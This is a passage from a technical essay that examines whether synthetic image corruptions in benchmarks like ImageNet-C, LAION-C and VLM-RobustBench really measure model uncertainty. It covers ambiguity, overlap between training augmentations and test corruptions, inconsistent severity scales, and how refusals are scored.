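Weiss and colleagues make a similar point about a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images, where a low confidence figure doesn't show which response is right. If confidence is low because of an implant that was rare in the training data, an expert can label the image, and developers can add it to that data. If the image contains too little information, the system can report a probability and let the patient decide about further tests. If somebody has uploaded something other than an ultrasound image, the system should reject it.

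### Can corruption create ambiguity?

By Weiss and colleagues' definition, A at level 5 is truly ambiguous too. So corruption can create ambiguity, whether or not benchmark designers intend it. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create it deliberately in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They corrupt images and have a pool of four models vote on the labels. In one example, lowering the contrast removes a dog's fur and snout and leaves a silhouette much like a black cat's. In another, noise fills in the open top of a handwritten 4 until it resembles a 9.

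These examples narrow the second objection. Corruption can create the ambiguity that comes from missing detail, but it doesn't identify images that were ambiguous to begin with. Islam and colleagues' method even has an optional filter that keeps only images every model labels correctly before corruption, so they can attribute any later disagreement to the damage. If the models split over the dumplings as the annotators did, the filter would keep A and discard B.

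The votes also come from models, and they partly reflect the models' own weaknesses. Heavy noise often increased the share of pictures labeled "frog", and blur often increased the share labeled "cat". People seem unlikely to see frogs in noise. Islam and colleagues found that mild corruption brought the models' votes closer to human label distributions than severe corruption did. This is weak evidence that damage reproduces human doubt, because people agree about most of these images, and models also agree when the damage is slight.

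Damaging an image can even reduce disagreement among annotators. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a small bird, and half the annotators label it "cat" while the other half label it "bird". If pixelation makes the bird unrecognizable, nearly everyone will answer "cat". The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a label fixed before the corruption, and these annotators label each copy anew.

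Ordinary datasets also contain images that people label differently. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows unaltered images that CIFAR-10 labels "cat", and the share of annotators who agreed with that label ranges from 4 to 100 per cent. The lowest figures may reflect wrong labels. The paper attributes ambiguous labels to subjective interpretation, imprecise task descriptions and poor image quality. Poor image quality supports the defenders' case, and it probably matters here because CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Even the "clean" ones have less detail than the ravioli photograph keeps at level 5.

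### Detecting damage and detecting ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues tested whether methods that are good at detecting corrupted images are also good at detecting ambiguous ones, as they would be if the two were interchangeable. They tried 16 methods for spotting risky inputs on handwritten digits and on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They made the ambiguous images by blending classes, for example to produce a digit that could be an 8 or a 3. The scores below are AUROCs for telling ordinary images from corrupted or ambiguous ones, so 0.5 is again chance.

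| Method | Corrupted digits | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted clothing | Ambiguous clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks, averaged | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| MDSA | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

MDSA measures how far a network's internal activity on an image is from its activity on the training images. Someone who tested only on corrupted digits would choose MDSA over the highest class probability to measure uncertainty. But MDSA does worse than chance at detecting ambiguous digits, because it gives them lower scores than ordinary digits.

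The experiment's design partly explains the size of this contrast. Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training data so that they would be familiar to the model, which leaves little for a method that looks for unfamiliar images to detect. Many of the ambiguous clothing images, such as a shoe blended with a bag, could not exist in reality. The experiment therefore shows that a method can be good at finding corrupted or ambiguous images and poor at finding the other kind, but it does not show how large the difference is for photographs or in VLMs. The results also give some support for using ordinary confidence, since the highest class probability was better at finding ambiguous images than corrupted ones.

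Ordinary test sets are a poor substitute for such generated images. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 standard test digits on which a network was least certain and picked out only 18 as potentially ambiguous. Some of the others weren't recognizable digits, and some were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

### Which kinds of uncertainty corruptions reach

The table below combines the two objections. "Fully" means a standard ImageNet-C corruption reproduces the source of uncertainty itself, and "partly" means it reproduces some of the effect.

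| Source of uncertainty | Example image | Reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | A dim hallway covered in coloured grain | Fully | The program adds random variation to each pixel, as a sensor does. |
| Compression | A photographed receipt with digits smeared by heavy JPEG compression | Fully | The program uses the same compression method. |
| Night and fog | A cyclist far down an unlit, foggy road | Partly | Contrast falls, but not according to distance, and the glare and the night-time scene are missing. |
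| Occlusion | A dog behind a sofa, with only its tail showing | Partly | Snow and frost hide scattered bits of the image, while a sofa hides the whole head. |
| Missing context | A tight crop of white powder in a bowl, either flour or icing sugar | Not at all | The packet that would settle it is outside the frame, and corruption only removes detail inside it. |
| Overlapping classes | The half-moon dumplings of image B | Not at all | Both names fit the clean image. |
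| Several valid labels | A cat and a bird, with one label allowed | Not at all | Both animals are visible, and the test accepts only one. |
| Subjective categories | A wedding guest with wet eyes and pressed lips, either sad or moved | Not at all | People read the same visible face differently. |
| Conflicting cues | A cake shaped like a running shoe, with one slice cut out | Not at all | The shape suggests a shoe and the sponge suggests a cake. Blur may hide the sponge and so end the conflict. |
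| Unfamiliar objects | A sharp picture of a fruit that the model has never seen | Not at all | Corruption makes known objects look strange, but the right answer stays on the model's list. |
| Underspecified questions | Two full glasses and one empty one, with the question "Is the glass full?" | Not at all | The question doesn't identify a glass, and corruption leaves the words unchanged. |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Phones usually smooth out noise before saving a picture, so real grain may look different from the grain the program adds. "Partly" is generous for occlusion, since *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) lists it among the disturbances missing from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich include a corruption outside their main 15 that imitates rain or mud on the lens, but that differs from a plant standing in front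 of a fridge. Kar and colleagues use the plant example to argue for corruptions based on the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

Corrupting images creates epistemic uncertainty, as the digits in MNIST-C showed, but a corrupted digit still has a correct label among the model's classes. When a model is shown an unfamiliar object, such as a fruit that isn't among its classes, every label it can choose is wrong.

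Seven of the 11 rows are marked "not at all", but the table doesn't show how common each kind of uncertainty is. Whether artificial damage misses most real uncertainty depends on the use. Most of the doubtful pictures sent to a plant-disease app may be out of focus or overexposed, and corruption tests would then cover much of the uncertainty that matters there. They might cover very little of it in a system that labels facial expressions. Neither Kar and colleagues nor Weiss and colleagues count the causes of uncertainty in any real stream of pictures. A developer could make a rough count by collecting pictures on which annotators disagreed and asking the annotators why.

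## The case for better-built corruptions and narrower claims

Some of these objections are to ImageNet-C's particular corruptions, and evaluators can use others. They can choose a more varied set, avoid corruptions that the model saw in training, and make the damage follow the layout of the scene. They can also make narrower claims. A pixelation test can support the claim that a model's confidence fell in step with its accuracy under pixelation, but not that its confidence tracks its accuracy in general.

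### Corruptions that repeat one another

Seven of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are kinds of noise or blur, so a model that copes with those two has nearly half of its score settled. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a selection that would better predict how models handle shifts in real data. They treat two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one makes a model more robust to the other. To measure this, they train three copies of a network: one on clean images only, one (*m*<sub>1</sub>) with corruption *c*<sub>1</sub> added to its training images, and one (*m*<sub>2</sub>) with *c*<sub>2</sub> added. Write *R* for a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap score is

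$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{clean}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 40 per cent of its accuracy under pixelation. Training on pixelation raises that to 70 per cent, and training on blur raises it to 55 per cent, which is half the gain. If training on pixelation gives 40 per cent of the gain that training on blur gives when both are tested on blur, the overlap score is the average of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.45.

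Laugros and colleagues computed this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five have an obvious visual meaning (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture. The categories also applied to 21 other networks, whose accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

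They then assembled thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 corruptions. For each, they correlated the 21 networks' accuracy losses with their losses on five datasets that nobody had corrupted artificially. Besides ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, these were ImageNet-A (images that standard networks get wrong), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings). Three properties of a benchmark raised the average correlation:

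- Number of categories: benchmarks of six corruptions averaged 0.668 when they drew on two categories and 0.716 when they drew on all six.
- Balance: benchmarks of 12 corruptions averaged 0.740 with two from each category and 0.680 when the split was most uneven.
- Size: with all six categories equally represented, going from six corruptions to 18 raised the average from 0.716 to 0.748.

ImageNet-Syn2Nat is based on these results. It has three corruptions from each category because the smallest category contains only three. Laugros and colleagues picked the combination of corruptions that overlap least within each category.

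| Natural dataset | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Correlation with ImageNet-Syn2Nat |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Mean | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The gain is modest. The squared correlation, which measures the share of the differences between networks that the synthetic score accounts for, rises on average from about 51 to 56 per cent. With only 21 networks, a gain of this size may partly reflect which networks were included, and the paper's significance tests only compare each correlation with zero. Laugros and colleagues also derived their three properties from the same five datasets on which they report the improvement. They do not explain the one clear loss, on ImageNet-V2. That loss matters because ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's own collection process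 and is probably the closest of the five to ordinary photographs.

Random benchmarks with three corruptions per category also averaged 0.748, so the result comes from the design rather than the particular 18 corruptions in ImageNet-Syn2Nat. Benchmark designers can easily apply this by covering more kinds of damage, with the same number of corruptions for each. But the study measured accuracy, and a selection that predicts accuracy losses on sketches may not predict confidence on dark photographs.

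### Training on damage that resembles the test

Developers often train on randomly altered copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. They usually leave out the test corruptions, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that leaving them out isn't enough, because other alterations can resemble them. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted, sheared or rotated copies of each original. None of these images had motion blur, but several shifted copies on top of each other look a lot like a blur. The networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, while networks trained with colour changes did not.

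To measure how closely an augmentation method resembles a corruption, Mintun and colleagues run images through a trained network before and after a transformation and record the values in its last hidden layer. They represent each transformation by the average change in those values over 100 images. Because an augmentation method generates transformations at random, they sample 100,000 of them and measure the distance from the corruption to the closest one, which they call the minimal sample distance.

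The distance is measured to the closest sample, not the average, because a few similar examples are enough to keep error low. Models trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise unless the share of noise was almost zero. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but poor for brightness.

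To test models on damage that looked different, Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions, such as sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure. They set the severities so that the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, was about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training, and they chose the ten corruptions before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

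| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain over ordinary training, old set | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
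| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All seven methods had higher errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, tied with AugMix on ImageNet-C but was barely better than ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix, which combines several common transformations, kept more of its advantage. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness showed no consistent change, which makes it unlikely that the new set is simply harder.

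Augmentation brings some general robustness, but ImageNet-C overstates it, and by different amounts for different methods. ImageNet-C-bar may overstate it too, because one of its corruptions resembles impulse noise, as Mintun and colleagues acknowledge. Without that corruption and the checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues propose holding some corruptions back, as with any other data, so that developers tune on one set and report results on a dissimilar one. They also suggest, but did not test, that studies may disagree about transfer to real shifts because only some of them compare damage that looks alike.

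The warning still applies. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that the top models for corruption robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, use only rule-based augmentation, which is mostly what Mintun and colleagues examined.

### What familiar damage does to a confidence test

A developer who trains a classifier on ImageNet knows which augmentations went into it, but nobody has a comparable list for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They conclude that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on such data.

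Testing a model on corruptions it has already learned to handle may leave out much of its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a VLM has seen plenty of pixelated food in training. On pixelated photos of ravioli, its confidence averages 0.80 and it is right 80 per cent of the time, so it is well calibrated on them. Users then photograph their plates through steamed-up lenses, which the model has rarely seen. Its confidence averages 0.78, but it is right only half the time. The pixelation result was correct, but it described damage whose effects the model had already learned. If the pictures in use will be pixelated, training on pixelation is good engineering and the test is a fair check of it, but the result shouldn't be carried over to steamed-up lenses.

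An evaluator also cannot assume that confidence generalizes exactly as accuracy does. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) compared augmentation methods on several measures, including error on corrupted images and a calibration error that resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The figures below are for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. Mixup blends pairs of training images along with their labels, and PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures.

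| Training | Error under corruption (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Mixup | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| AugMix | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| PixMix | 30.5 | 8.1 |

Mixup hardly reduces error under corruption but cuts calibration error by more than half. AugMix makes far fewer errors than Mixup but is worse calibrated. The increases in error that Mintun and colleagues found therefore don't show how much calibration would suffer on corruptions unlike the training augmentations. To measure that, an evaluator also has to record the model's confidence on the held-out corruptions.

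For models with unknown training data, Li and colleagues propose corruptions so artificial that the web is unlikely to contain them. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six, each at five intensities. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other images. The others add geometric shapes, digital glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

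A large network classified 99.8 per cent of the clean images correctly, but only 45.2 per cent of LAION-C's mosaics and 51.2 per cent of its vertical-line images. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6 and 93.6 per cent. The information was still in the pictures, so much of the difficulty had been unfamiliarity, as with MNIST-C's corrupted digits. This would make LAION-C a useful test of epistemic uncertainty. Before the extra training, the network's confidence on mosaics should have averaged about 0.45, even though the pictures supported a much higher accuracy.

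Mosaic corruptions, however, don't occur in real kitchens. Li and colleagues think that web-trained models have probably seen every realistic corruption. If that is right, no test can be both realistic and unfamiliar to the model. It seems best to test realistic corruptions to see how a model handles conditions it has probably met, test artificial ones to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions, and report the results separately, because an average would not show how the model does on either.

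### Damage that follows the scene

For the realistic half, Kar and colleagues built 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20, most of which need the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. Fog follows the standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

*R* is the clean brightness at pixel *x*, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance and *β* the thickness of the fog. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through, which was 74 per cent at 10 metres and 5 per cent at 100 in the earlier example (*β* = 0.03 per metre). In fog of brightness 0.8, a pedestrian's dark coat of brightness 0.2 has an apparent brightness of 0.36 at 10 metres and 0.77 at 100, nearly the same as the fog around it.

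To imitate poor focus, the program cuts the scene into layers by distance, keeps one region sharp, and blurs each layer according to its distance from that region. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a 3D cloud of points, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps, and merges the views, so near objects smear more than far ones. To simulate occlusion, the program needs a full 3D model of the room. It moves the viewpoint until one object hides part of another, and can control how much is hidden.

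The evidence that the results are realistic is limited. Labeled photographs with real damage are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects on 200 images with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. They ran a network that estimates which way each surface faces, and its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the After Effects images less well. This test supports the realism of only the focus effects, and only by comparison with another simulation. For real photographs and YouTube clips, they show example predictions but usually have no correct answers to score them against.

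Few datasets include distances, but software can estimate them from a single picture. On 1,280 images, errors on corruptions made with estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on those made with true distances. Kar and colleagues could therefore apply some of their corruptions to ImageNet, and they report that RobustBench added the resulting benchmark in 2022. Models rank broadly as they do on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. For instance, adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version, which would be expected if part of the gain came from the training images' resemblance to ImageNet-C.

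Newer work replaces the formulas with image generators. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons to a diffusion model, a system that generates pictures from text. Each one applies snow, fog or a cartoon style to one class of object, at an adjustable strength. The benchmark covers 14 such changes, and the team used it to test more than 40 classifiers. A generator can also change the surroundings, for example by covering the ground in snow, which no ImageNet-C corruption does.

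Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with real photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset that labels weather conditions separately. On the generated images, the accuracy of a network trained on OOD-CV stayed near 95 per cent up to the middle of the slider's range and then declined, most steeply in fog. At every setting, the network was more accurate than on the real bad-weather photographs. They attribute this gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also be too easy. Either way, a developer who relied on the generated images would overestimate the model's accuracy in real bad weather.

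Generated images also lack one advantage of corrupted photographs, which keep the label of the original. A generated image's label comes only from the instruction to the generator, and with the slider turned up the image may no longer show the object at all. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter to discard such images. On hand-labeled examples, it caught 88 per cent of them and wrongly discarded 12 per cent of the valid ones. In a user study of the filtered benchmark, about 1 per cent of the images didn't show their class. Like leaving out severity level 5, filtering may also remove images on which a good model should be unsure. Dünkel and colleagues also concede that a slider may change more than the weather, because the generator has learned biases from its training data.

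None of this establishes how the effects of different degradations combine, since even the benchmark by Becker and colleagues, which includes 59 degradations from three research traditions, applies them one at a time.

### What better corruptions still cannot reach

The repairs help most with the two rows of the coverage table marked "partly". Accounting for distance makes simulated fog thicken properly, and moving the viewpoint can put a whole sofa in front of the dog. The repairs could also cover missing context. Kar and colleagues already render scenes with different fields of view, and an evaluator could crop a photograph of flour to remove the packet. "Flour" would still be a fair label because the uncropped photograph shows the packet.

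Synthetic corruptions can partly reproduce conflicting cues. LAION-C's mosaics and stickers add local details that contradict an object's overall shape, but the original object is still the right answer. The right answer is less clear for a cake shaped like a running shoe.

In each of these cases, the evaluator starts with a fuller picture in which the answer is plain, records the answer, and then hides something. The photograph of the cat and the bird has no fuller version, since both animals are already in full view. A better corruption changes *c* in the formula for average accuracy, but the formula still has a single *y*. The same goes for the half-moon dumplings and the wedding guest, and the unfamiliar fruit still has no correct label. LAION-C excludes photographs like the one of the cat and the bird. Both animals are among its 16 classes, and Li and colleagues removed by hand any image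 that contained objects from more than one class.

The question "Is the glass full?" shows a limit of this method. An evaluator could create its ambiguity in a controlled way by corrupting the question instead of the image, starting with "Is the left glass full?", where the answer is yes, and deleting "left". But "yes" would no longer be the only reasonable answer, and a model that asked which glass was meant would lose a point. To score it fairly, the evaluator would have to replace the clean-image label with a list of acceptable responses or a record of what people said.

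## Does a severity level measure uncertainty?

Evaluators who expect confidence to be lower at level 4 than at level 2 assume that the answer is less certain at level 4. Those who average results for noise, blur and fog at level 3 assume that level 3 means roughly the same thing for each corruption. Both assumptions need checking, because a severity level only selects settings in a program.

### How much each level changes a picture

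Becker and colleagues measured what the levels do to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset for object detection. They first classified each kind of damage by its main cause and its visible effect. The cause is the stage at which the damage enters the picture, which can be the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing software, or the transfer of the file. Visible effects include noise, blur and lost resolution. For example, a badly focused lens and an overactive smoothing program both blur the picture, but at different stages. Combining cause and effect gives 12 groups.

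They then compared every damaged copy with its original, using three measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared difference between pixel values, in decibels. Higher means closer to the original.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and is 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the two images in the internal features of a trained network. It is 0 for identical images.

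With pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR is 10 log<sub>10</sub>(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between the clean and corrupted pixels. Gaussian noise at level 1 has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the MSE should be about 0.0064 and the PSNR 21.9 dB. Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB, slightly higher, probably because clipping removes some of the noise.

These are some of their LPIPS results:

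| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Fog | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian blur, ARNIQA | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

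The strongest pixelation changes a picture about as much as the weakest noise. Their PSNRs are also similar, at 23.5 dB for the pixelation and 22.3 dB for the noise. If a model's confidence falls more under level 3 noise than under level 3 pixelation, the reason may simply be that the noise was stronger.

The order of levels within a corruption is more reliable but not guaranteed. Elastic distortion, which bends the image, is milder at level 3 than at level 1 on both LPIPS and PSNR. Even where the order holds, the steps are uneven. The LPIPS of ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur rises by 0.145 between levels 1 and 2 but by 0.060 between levels 3 and 4. This affects any score that treats the levels as evenly spaced. For example, one measure in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) is the slope of a straight line fitted to a model's error at successive levels. If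 a model's errors under elastic distortion rose and fell exactly with LPIPS, its slope over levels 1 to 5 would be slightly negative, and the model would appear to improve as severity increased.

The last two rows of the table show operators from ARNIQA and ImageNet-C that are both named "Gaussian Blur" in their code. ARNIQA rates image quality, and its operators come from a field that spaces levels so that viewers see comparable steps in quality. ImageNet-C was designed to stress-test classifiers. ARNIQA's level 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and its levels 3 and 4 are close to ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2 on both LPIPS and PSNR.

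Even the ImageNet-C scale is easy to misapply. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* places its blur near level 2, based on a nominal standard deviation of 2 pixels. But the blur's five-pixel window cuts off the tails of the bell curve, leaving an actual spread of about 1.3 pixels. Both models in that study lost 3 points of accuracy on 100 images, which is weak evidence of how they would do under the full blur.

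Measuring the distortion doesn't give a single scale either. Fog at level 1 is worse than Gaussian noise at level 3 by PSNR (13.9 against 15.8), but much milder by LPIPS (0.206 against 0.513). This is plausible, since fog changes the brightness of nearly every pixel but leaves outlines visible.

Some of the published figures also look faulty. The ARNIQA version of a contrast change has a PSNR of 37.4 at level 3 but 0.9 at levels 1, 2 and 4, which would require almost every pixel to flip between black and white. Five of the 24 ARNIQA operators have the PSNR of an unchanged image at every level. Blurs from the two families that match closely on the other two measures differ by a factor of 27 on 1 − SSIM, so SSIM seems to have been calculated differently for each family.

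Becker and colleagues then ran object detectors on COCO-Degradation, the benchmark they built from all 59 operators. They scored each detector by its percentage drop in mean average precision, which measures how well it finds the right objects and places boxes around them. At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C-style damage generally hurt their main detector, YOLOv10-m, more than ARNIQA damage did, and simulated camera and system faults sometimes caused abrupt failures. They used three other detectors to check whether the trends held across designs. They attribute the difference between ImageNet-C-style and ARNIQA damage to the two families' design goals. But if the detector tests used the same code as the measurements, some of the difference may arise because several ARNIQA operators did nothing. Elastic distortion needs separate treatment because the program bends the image without moving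 the correct boxes, so a detector can lose points for finding an object in its new position.

Their software library lets users request damage by measured strength instead of by the original level number, which would make the two Gaussian blurs more comparable. But Becker and colleagues warn against using distortion strength as "a surrogate for semantic difficulty". A measure that compares two pictures pixel by pixel or patch by patch doesn't account for what people want to know about them.

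### When mild damage hurts more than severe damage

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how well visible severity predicts difficulty for VLMs. It applied 42 corruptions at low, middle and high strength, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in total. In the main comparison, nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which test expert knowledge and reasoning and have up to ten options.

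The table shows how many percentage points of MMBench accuracy two model families lost, on average, at low, middle and high strength.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | Middle | High | InternVL3.5: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
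| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation, was the most harmful corruption for every model on MMBench, with a worst loss of 33.9 points. The weakest frosted-glass blur cost far more than the strongest JPEG compression. Saxena and colleagues' own headline example compares that blur, which cost the nine models 8.1 points on average, with severe darkening, which cost 1.6. (Their breakdown by family gives 4.0 for brightness in the Qwen models, but that is still less than the 7.0 for glass blur.)

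In all four model families, glass blur also became less harmful as it got stronger. The usual algorithm swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and Saxena and colleagues list only the amount of smoothing as changing. Perhaps stronger smoothing hides some of the jagged edges that the swaps create. If so, the "high" setting adds blur while removing some of what confuses the models.

Saxena and colleagues also counted how often a model lost less accuracy when a corruption was made stronger. This happened at least once for 30.2 per cent of model-and-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Chance could explain part of these rates. If a corruption has no effect at any strength, its three measured losses will come out in random order, and five of the six possible orders contain a decrease. On MMMU-Pro, half of the results at high strength were within one point of clean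 accuracy or better, and a single question changes accuracy by 0.19 points. Saxena and colleagues argue that sampling variance can't explain the decreases because they fixed the random seeds, but a different sample of questions could easily reorder such small losses. The reversal for glass blur is stronger evidence because it is larger and recurs across families.

Some of the most harmful changes destroy no information. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1, although both changes are exactly reversible. An ideal observer who knew about the change would be as certain as before. Except on questions whose right answer the change alters, the lost accuracy therefore comes from the models' trouble with unfamiliar pictures, which is epistemic uncertainty. So ranking corruptions by how many errors they cause wouldn't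 fix the severity scale if the scale is meant to show how much information about the answer remains in the image.

### What the damage removes depends on the question

Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel photograph shows a red car in a driveway, with a hedge and sky behind it. The car's licence plate is 40 pixels wide and has seven characters. Pixelation at level 5 leaves the plate ten blocks wide, which is fewer than one and a half blocks per character and too few to read. The sky and hedge still fill hundreds of blocks, so a viewer can tell that the car is red and outdoors. Converting the original photograph to greyscale would instead hide the car's colour but barely affect how readable the plate is.

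| Question | Pixelated, level 5 | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Is this indoors or outdoors? | Answerable | Answerable |
| What colour is the car? | Answerable | Mostly guesswork |
| What is the plate number? | Unreadable | Answerable |

Pixelation is more severe than greyscale if the question is a car's plate number, but less severe if the question is its colour, so no single severity number can rank the two correctly for both questions. In the notation of the information argument, uncertainty is *H*(*Y*|*Z*), where the question determines *Y* and the program that corrupts the image controls only *Z*, the corrupted copy.

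Difficulty also depends on the answer options. Beige blocks may be enough to tell ravioli from pizza but not from gyoza, so replacing the incorrect options in a multiple-choice test can make it easier or harder even when the image stays the same.

Saxena and colleagues measured one part of this dependence by asking the same questions without the image. Seeing the clean image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can reach a larger share of their correct answers from the text alone. Blurring the image, however strongly, does not make those answers uncertain. Dividing the accuracy lost to a corruption by the accuracy gained from the clean image gives the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes. The strongest zoom blur removed 24.7 per cent of this benefit on MMBench and 77.6 per cent on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro figure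 is less stable because the gain used as the divisor is small, but the gap is large for two tests that used the same settings.

In two settings, both on MMMU-Pro, one small Qwen model did worse with the damaged image than with no image at all. The damaged image seems to have misled the model, because if the corruption had only removed evidence, the model could have relied on the text and done no worse than it did without the image.

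### When the clean-image label stops being the right answer

If someone asks for the plate number in the pixelated photograph, the right reply is "I can't tell". A test that keeps the clean-image label marks that reply wrong. Saxena and colleagues instructed models in their standard prompt to respond with only the letter of an option, and counted a reply as correct only if the letter matched. With four options and no usable evidence, a model that guesses scores 25 per cent on average, while a model that declines scores zero.

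Leaving out refusals causes a different error from counting them as mistakes. Suppose a model sees 100 damaged plates, answers for 20, gets 18 right, and declines the other 80. Its accuracy is 18 per cent if the evaluator counts refusals as mistakes and 90 per cent if the evaluator drops them. Neither figure shows whether the refusals were justified. That depends on how many of the 80 plates were still readable, which the clean-image labels don't record.

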